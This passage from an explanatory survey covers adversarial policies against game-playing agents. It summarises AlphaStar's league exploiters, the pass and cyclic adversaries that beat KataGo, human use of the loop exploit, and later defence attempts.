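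Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on the particular agents they trained with. They trained pairs of agents together in five separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. They then matched the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run. If $\bar D$ is the average score for agents from the same run and $\bar O$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

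$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a small game of laser tag, agents scored 30.44 on average with their training partner and 20.03 with an agent they had not trained with, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. A parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) reduced these losses to about 6% and 15%. In two other games, where agents had little need to coordinate, the loss was negligible with or without this method.

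The unfamiliar agents had trained in exactly the same way and were not trying to exploit anyone. The measure therefore shows how narrowly agents can adapt to one another, as Bansal and colleagues had noticed with simulated robots, but it doesn't estimate how badly an agent could do against an opponent that is trying to exploit it.

### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale to the later version of AlphaStar. Twelve agents trained at once in a "league". Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, an agent left a frozen copy of itself in the league for others to play against. Only the main agents had to become good all-round players.

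| Agent | Trains against | Leaves a frozen copy | Returns to its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and past players, with extra games against those it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents | After beating all three in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Whenever it leaves a copy |
| League exploiter | Past players from the whole league | After beating all of them in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability when it leaves a copy |

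A main exploiter trains to find weaknesses in the current main agents. When it wins too rarely to learn much, it trains against their earlier versions. After saving a frozen copy of itself, it restarts from a network that imitates human games, which encourages it to find a different weakness instead of refining the last one. A league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. The main agents then train against the frozen exploiters and have to learn to beat them.

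The league doesn't choose past opponents uniformly. If an agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, the usual rule picks that opponent with a probability proportional to

$$f(x) = (1 - x)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on harder opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent therefore plays the harder opponent 25 times as often, and wastes fewer games on weak ones than it would in fictitious self-play.

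Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and less training. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo ratings. It also improved the league's relative population performance, which compares two sets of agents when each plays its best mixture. They used this as a measure of exploitability, but it can only reveal weaknesses that some agent in the comparison can already exploit.

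Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. Simple self-play produced a high Elo rating, but its agents more often lost the ability to beat their own past versions. Adding games against past players reduced this forgetting.

The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on StarCraft's official ladder. Their opponents had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it and plan against it. The exploiters had that chance, but they all started from imitations of human play, which made a game as complicated as StarCraft easier to learn and probably also kept their search closer to strategies that people use. The adversaries that beat the simulated robots, by contrast, started from random weights.

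## What the earlier results predicted, and what happened in Go

By 2022, researchers had used purpose-built opponents to beat poker programs, simulated robots and DeepMind's Go agents. Nobody had yet published such a win against an agent undoubtedly stronger than every human. Explicit forecasts about such agents were rare, and most of what now looks like a prediction can be inferred only in hindsight.

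### Forecasts made before the attack

Gleave made the clearest forecast in mid-2020. He told Filan that any agent trained by self-play in a complicated enough game would probably have situations where its network generalises badly, and that an adversary could push it into them. He suspected that even a state-of-the-art network would lose to such an adversary if it played without search. He said Monte-Carlo tree search would make the attack "much harder", because the adversary would have to fool the network even after the search had looked ahead to the consequences of a blunder.

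Filan replied that adversarial policies might exist in that setting too. As a casual Go player, he often fell for moves that looked like a standard opening but needed a different response. Gleave thought this was a good intuition, but neither put a probability on an attack succeeding.

In later slides, which cite work from 2021, Gleave and colleagues list Go and chess as games to attack next, and one slide is titled "Future Work: Attack State-of-the-Art Systems". That slide directly follows one on the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that cycles become rare among strong players, so they may have wanted to test that idea. But the list doesn't show that they expected the attacks to succeed, since researchers also attack systems they expect to hold up.

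MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) also made no forecast about Go, though it linked the robots' weakness to the technique behind AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. It suggested that adversarial policies might be easier to defend against than other attacks, because retrained robots had forced their adversaries to fall back on familiar tricks such as tripping.

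The most specific warning was about KataGo itself. Wang and colleagues credit Michael Dennis, who had also worked on the robot attacks, with a board position that inspired their project. They publish a hand-built position of this kind in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any two others. Black's stones eventually surround and capture a large white group. A single mistake by Black loses the game, and when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. KataGo could therefore misplay an easy position, but it wasn't clear that an opponent could steer it into one.

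### Why Go looked like a hard case

Wang and colleagues write that they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they had several good reasons to expect this.

A Go program trains entirely against an opponent trying to beat it, whereas an image classifier normally sees pictures that nobody designed to fool it. The Go program's ordinary results should therefore be a better guide to its worst-case performance. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that a Go attacker has few options, since it can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, and that a zero-sum game has no basic conflict between playing well and being robust.

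Self-play should also remove easy exploits. If a copy of the program finds a winning trick, the program loses games to it and learns to avoid it. KataGo had trained on nearly 57 million games. Search can then reveal an error before the program moves. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

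Some evidence suggested that more skilled systems were more robust. Gleave told Filan that people whose opinions he respected expected adversarial examples to disappear once image classifiers matched human accuracy on natural images. When Lan and colleagues ranked four Go programs by how hard it was to trick them into a bad move, the order matched their playing strength. The robots had been mediocre at their games, so poor play could have explained their failures.

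### Training an opponent for KataGo

The KataGo network under attack was the strongest one with a reliable rating at the time. Training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with 512 visits per move its rating is about 4,500, on a scale where the best human had 3,845.

The Go attack uses a method called victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's search works much like DeepMind's approximate best response, and also predicts KataGo's replies from KataGo's network alone. A second version runs a full search for every reply, which takes far more computation.

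The adversary starts from random weights, so at first it loses almost every game. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak KataGo networks and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, usually 50% or 75%. They also kept the part of KataGo's training that teaches the network to predict extra facts about each game, such as who will own each point at the end. The adversary can learn to predict these even from games it loses.

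The adversary's network is small. Evaluating one position takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

### An opponent that wins by passing

Wang and colleagues first attacked KataGo without search. Their "pass-adversary" won 1,047 of 1,048 games after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of KataGo's. It secures one corner and leaves a few stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passes too early and loses under computer scoring, because of the same dead-stone rule that DeepMind's adversary had exploited.

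In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before passing, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 135 points. It was in fact one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Since human players would have given KataGo the win, some people suspected that it passed as a courtesy, as a person might when a game is already decided. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make KataGo behave this way, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. This is right, but KataGo trained on many rule sets. Its creator, David Wu, estimated that the one used in these games accounted for a few per cent of the training data, or up to 20% if one ignores small differences in the rules.

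The exploit also weakened quickly as KataGo searched more. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A more compute-intensive version of the adversary's search raised that to 88%, but it won only 8% of games against 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked against 32.

The error was also easy to trigger. A program that placed stones at random along the outermost free points won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. Most of the robots, by contrast, had almost never lost to random opponents.

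Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a rule against passing while a move could still affect the result. The patched program never lost to the pass-adversary and was about as strong as the original, winning 46% of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch introduced a new weakness. In a seki, whichever of two opposing groups moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. At the end of the game, the patched KataGo may have no other move left and, since it cannot pass, it has to give up its stones. When Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to set up this situation in game after game against the patched version, whereas the original KataGo passed and won.

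### An opponent that captures a loop of stones

Training a new adversary from random weights against the patched program produced the "cyclic adversary". The victims progressed over 28 stages, from a tiny early network without search to the full network with 131,072 visits per move. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games, because each game against a victim that searches takes a lot of compute. The adversary uses 600 visits per move.

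| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain because each comes from only 50 games. The true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between 58% and 84%. Wang and colleagues also ran that search on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than a search with the same number of visits on one thread. Even so, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and KataGo at that setting is far stronger than any human.

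In a typical game analysed by Wang and colleagues, KataGo uses 1,600 visits per move and rates its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. From move 20 the adversary builds a small square group that any player would consider dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that end up forming a closed loop, which the adversary then encloses from outside over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189 KataGo could save its stones with a move that a human beginner might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses them all.

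KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. To check that the loop was responsible, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The loop was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clear in a few channels of the 26th layer, and later training on such positions changed the same channels. These results support Wu's suggestion that the network loses track when information travels around a loop, but don't prove it.

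The loop also explains why search helps so little. Gleave had expected search to expose blunders by revealing their consequences. But if the network misjudges the group in every position before the capture, the search keeps averaging the same error until it reads that far. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten decisive positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time with a billion.

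The adversary learned to set traps that deeper searches missed. Early in training, it relied on captures only a move or two away, which worked against KataGo without search but failed against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Later, the victim made its decisive mistake more moves before the capture. In a sample of 25 wins against a victim with little search, the fastest capture took an average of 6.4 moves after the mistake, compared with 8.4 in 25 wins against a victim with ten million visits.

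A very early KataGo network sometimes did better against the adversary than the strong ones did. As the adversary learned to beat the full network playing without search, it won less often against this much weaker victim. Like a human beginner, the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The analysis by Wang and colleagues suggests that it was no better at recognizing the threat.

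### How the forecasts compare with the result

The table separates what people had said in advance from what one could have inferred from earlier experiments.

| Expectation | Basis before November 2022 | Outcome with KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| A network without search would lose | Gleave's forecast to Filan | Both adversaries won over 99% of games |
| Tree search would make the attack much harder | Gleave's forecast to Filan | 32 visits stopped the pass-adversary, but ten million did not stop the cyclic one |
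| Adversarial policies might be easier to defend against than other attacks | MIT Technology Review | KataGo learned to resist the first cyclic adversary but not its successors |
| The attack would be cheap | Robot attacks, with under 3% of the victim's training steps | 0.13% and 14.0% of KataGo's training compute |
| The adversary would be a weak player | Robots that won without standing up | A Go novice beat both adversaries |
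| The victim would misjudge the final count | DeepMind's dead-stone exploit | The pass-adversary won this way |
| A patch would lead to a different exploit | Retrained robots that a new adversary tripped up | The cyclic adversary followed the ban on early passing |

Gleave was right that a network would lose without search, and broadly right that search would make an attack "much harder". The cyclic adversary needed about a hundred times as much computing as the pass-adversary, though some of that went into getting around the patch. But search did not protect a superhuman program from attack.

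Training the cyclic adversary took little compute only in comparison with training its victim, KataGo. It would have taken six years on a single V100, whereas a robot adversary trained overnight on an ordinary processor. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary that had used 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of games at 4,096 visits, so a successful attack needs less than the full 14.0%. A well-funded attacker could afford to train either version, but a hobbyist could not.

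The evidence that the adversaries were weak is stronger in Go than it had been for the robots. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass-adversary even more easily. Wang and colleagues then put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It was at a disadvantage there because its search still modeled its opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling its human opponents accurately would have helped much, since the adversary also does worse against other KataGo networks.

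The earlier work did not predict well what would happen after a patch. Once the runner was retrained, its next adversary beat it by tripping it, which is closer to normal play. KataGo's next adversary was just as strange as the first and worked even when KataGo used far more search. The earlier studies also gave no sign that loops of stones would be a weakness. Wu knew that Go networks could misjudge them, but Wang and colleagues learned of this only after their adversary had exploited it.

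Some of the reasons for expecting Go to be difficult were right. Self-play seems to have removed the simplest exploits, since none of the hand-written attacks worked well against the patched KataGo, and search corrected many individual mistakes. But self-play and search were not enough against an opponent that could practise for a million games against a fixed victim.

### What no earlier study had shown

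The cyclic adversary also won games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without having trained against them. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and a beginner-level player would normally have no chance. The adversary was also using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions must often have been wrong.

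A person could use the exploit more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people had set up, the strongest available on the same public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent practically every time. He later beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

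Pelrine describes the method in steps that another player can follow. The attacker places a small group as bait, lets the program surround it, and then encloses the program's stones from outside. The capture has to be certain before the program detects the danger, and the attacker needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

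People had found exploits in live play before, such as leading creeps around the map in Dota 2. In Go, a person learned one from a trained adversary and used it against programs without needing to query their networks. An attacker could therefore find a weakness in a public program and try it on a private one. But the cyclic exploit may be unusually easy to copy because people can understand the plan. Nobody has shown that a human could reproduce the exact way a simulated robot falls over.

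### Who first beat a superhuman Go agent

Timbers and colleagues had already used a similar method to beat a Go agent in 2020, and in 2022 they beat a stronger one that may have been superhuman. Wang and colleagues describe that work as concurrent, which is fair for the 2022 conference paper, but the 2020 preprint included both the method and the passing exploit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* treats the two attacks as the same general approach, reinforcement learning combined with a computationally intensive tree search.

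Who first beat a superhuman agent depends partly on which version of the KataGo paper is used. The first version, from November 2022, contained only the pass-adversary. In later tests, this adversary could reliably beat KataGo only up to eight visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues rate KataGo at about 3,063. Their lowest estimate for DeepMind's 2022 victim is higher, so by their figures DeepMind's adversary had beaten a stronger player.

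The cyclic adversary, which appeared in the second version, changed this. It beat KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is clearly superhuman, whereas it is debatable whether DeepMind's victim was. Anyone can download KataGo and check the result, as Wu and others did. DeepMind's researchers developed this kind of attack first and may have been the first to beat a superhuman agent with it, but Wang and colleagues gave the first demonstration that others could verify. They also showed that amateurs could beat the adversary, which DeepMind's paper did not test.

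### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions where the loop attack was already under way. He chose these positions by hand and included pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn to count them. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won 5.9% of games against the newest large network without search, and none of 50 games when that network used 32 visits of search.

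Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games when they searched with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games when they searched with 100,000, still by capturing loops. They roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, so the defence had made the attack require several times more compute. The retrained adversary's win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

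In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested defences more thoroughly, trying three approaches. They judged a program by whether it still made losing mistakes that a human would avoid, how much computing an attacker needed, and whether extra search could overcome the weakness.

The first was Wu's training on chosen positions, which had by then continued for over a year. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

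They then trained new adversaries against each program. The table gives their results, apart from the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Victim | New attack | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
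| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

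All the other attacks in the table captured loops, which varied in size, location or the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues found these variations about equally easy for a human to handle. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular loops without learning the general idea. In the nine-round experiment, it could beat every earlier adversary and still lose to the next one.

The separate adversary in that experiment is the best check on the defence because it took no part in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet capture loops, but it learned to capture them anyway. It used less than 5% as much computing as its victim. The defence protected KataGo against this adversary when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. However, the adversary from the last round, which had used 26% as much computing as the victim, still won 42% of games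 when KataGo had a much higher search budget.

The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits per move to reach the level of the top human players. The original cyclic adversary, without any retraining, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, if it is a cause at all. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups without ever needing it to work for loops. This explanation fits the robot results, but the researchers could not test it directly because they did not train a strong Go program without self-play.

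The suggestion that adversarial policies might be easy to defend against was partly right. Training KataGo to beat one adversary takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But each defence has worked mainly against the attacks it was trained on.

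### Newer KataGo networks and chess engines

These tests are more than two years old. KataGo's developers wrote on 15 September 2026 that the project's public training run was going well with new transformer models. The new architecture alone probably hasn't removed the weakness, since the earlier vision transformer had it too. But that network came from a smaller project and had not trained on loop positions. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the new models, or on any official KataGo network released after May 2024, so their resistance to a new adversary is unknown.

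No comparable attack on a strong chess engine seems to have appeared either. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) has a similar-sounding aim, but it tests models that learn chess by predicting the next move in a written game. One of its adversaries chooses whichever legal move makes the model most likely to answer with an illegal one. Another uses a separate predictor that infers the board position from the model's internal state, and picks the move that makes this prediction least accurate. These attacks test whether a model keeps track of the pieces. A chess engine has the rules programmed in and never plays an illegal move, so the attacks don't show whether an opponent playing legally could trick it into losing.

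DeepMind's failed attempt in 2020, which did not use a series of weaker victims for training, therefore remains the closest parallel. Chess engines may be harder to exploit than KataGo, but the published experiments have not seriously tested this.
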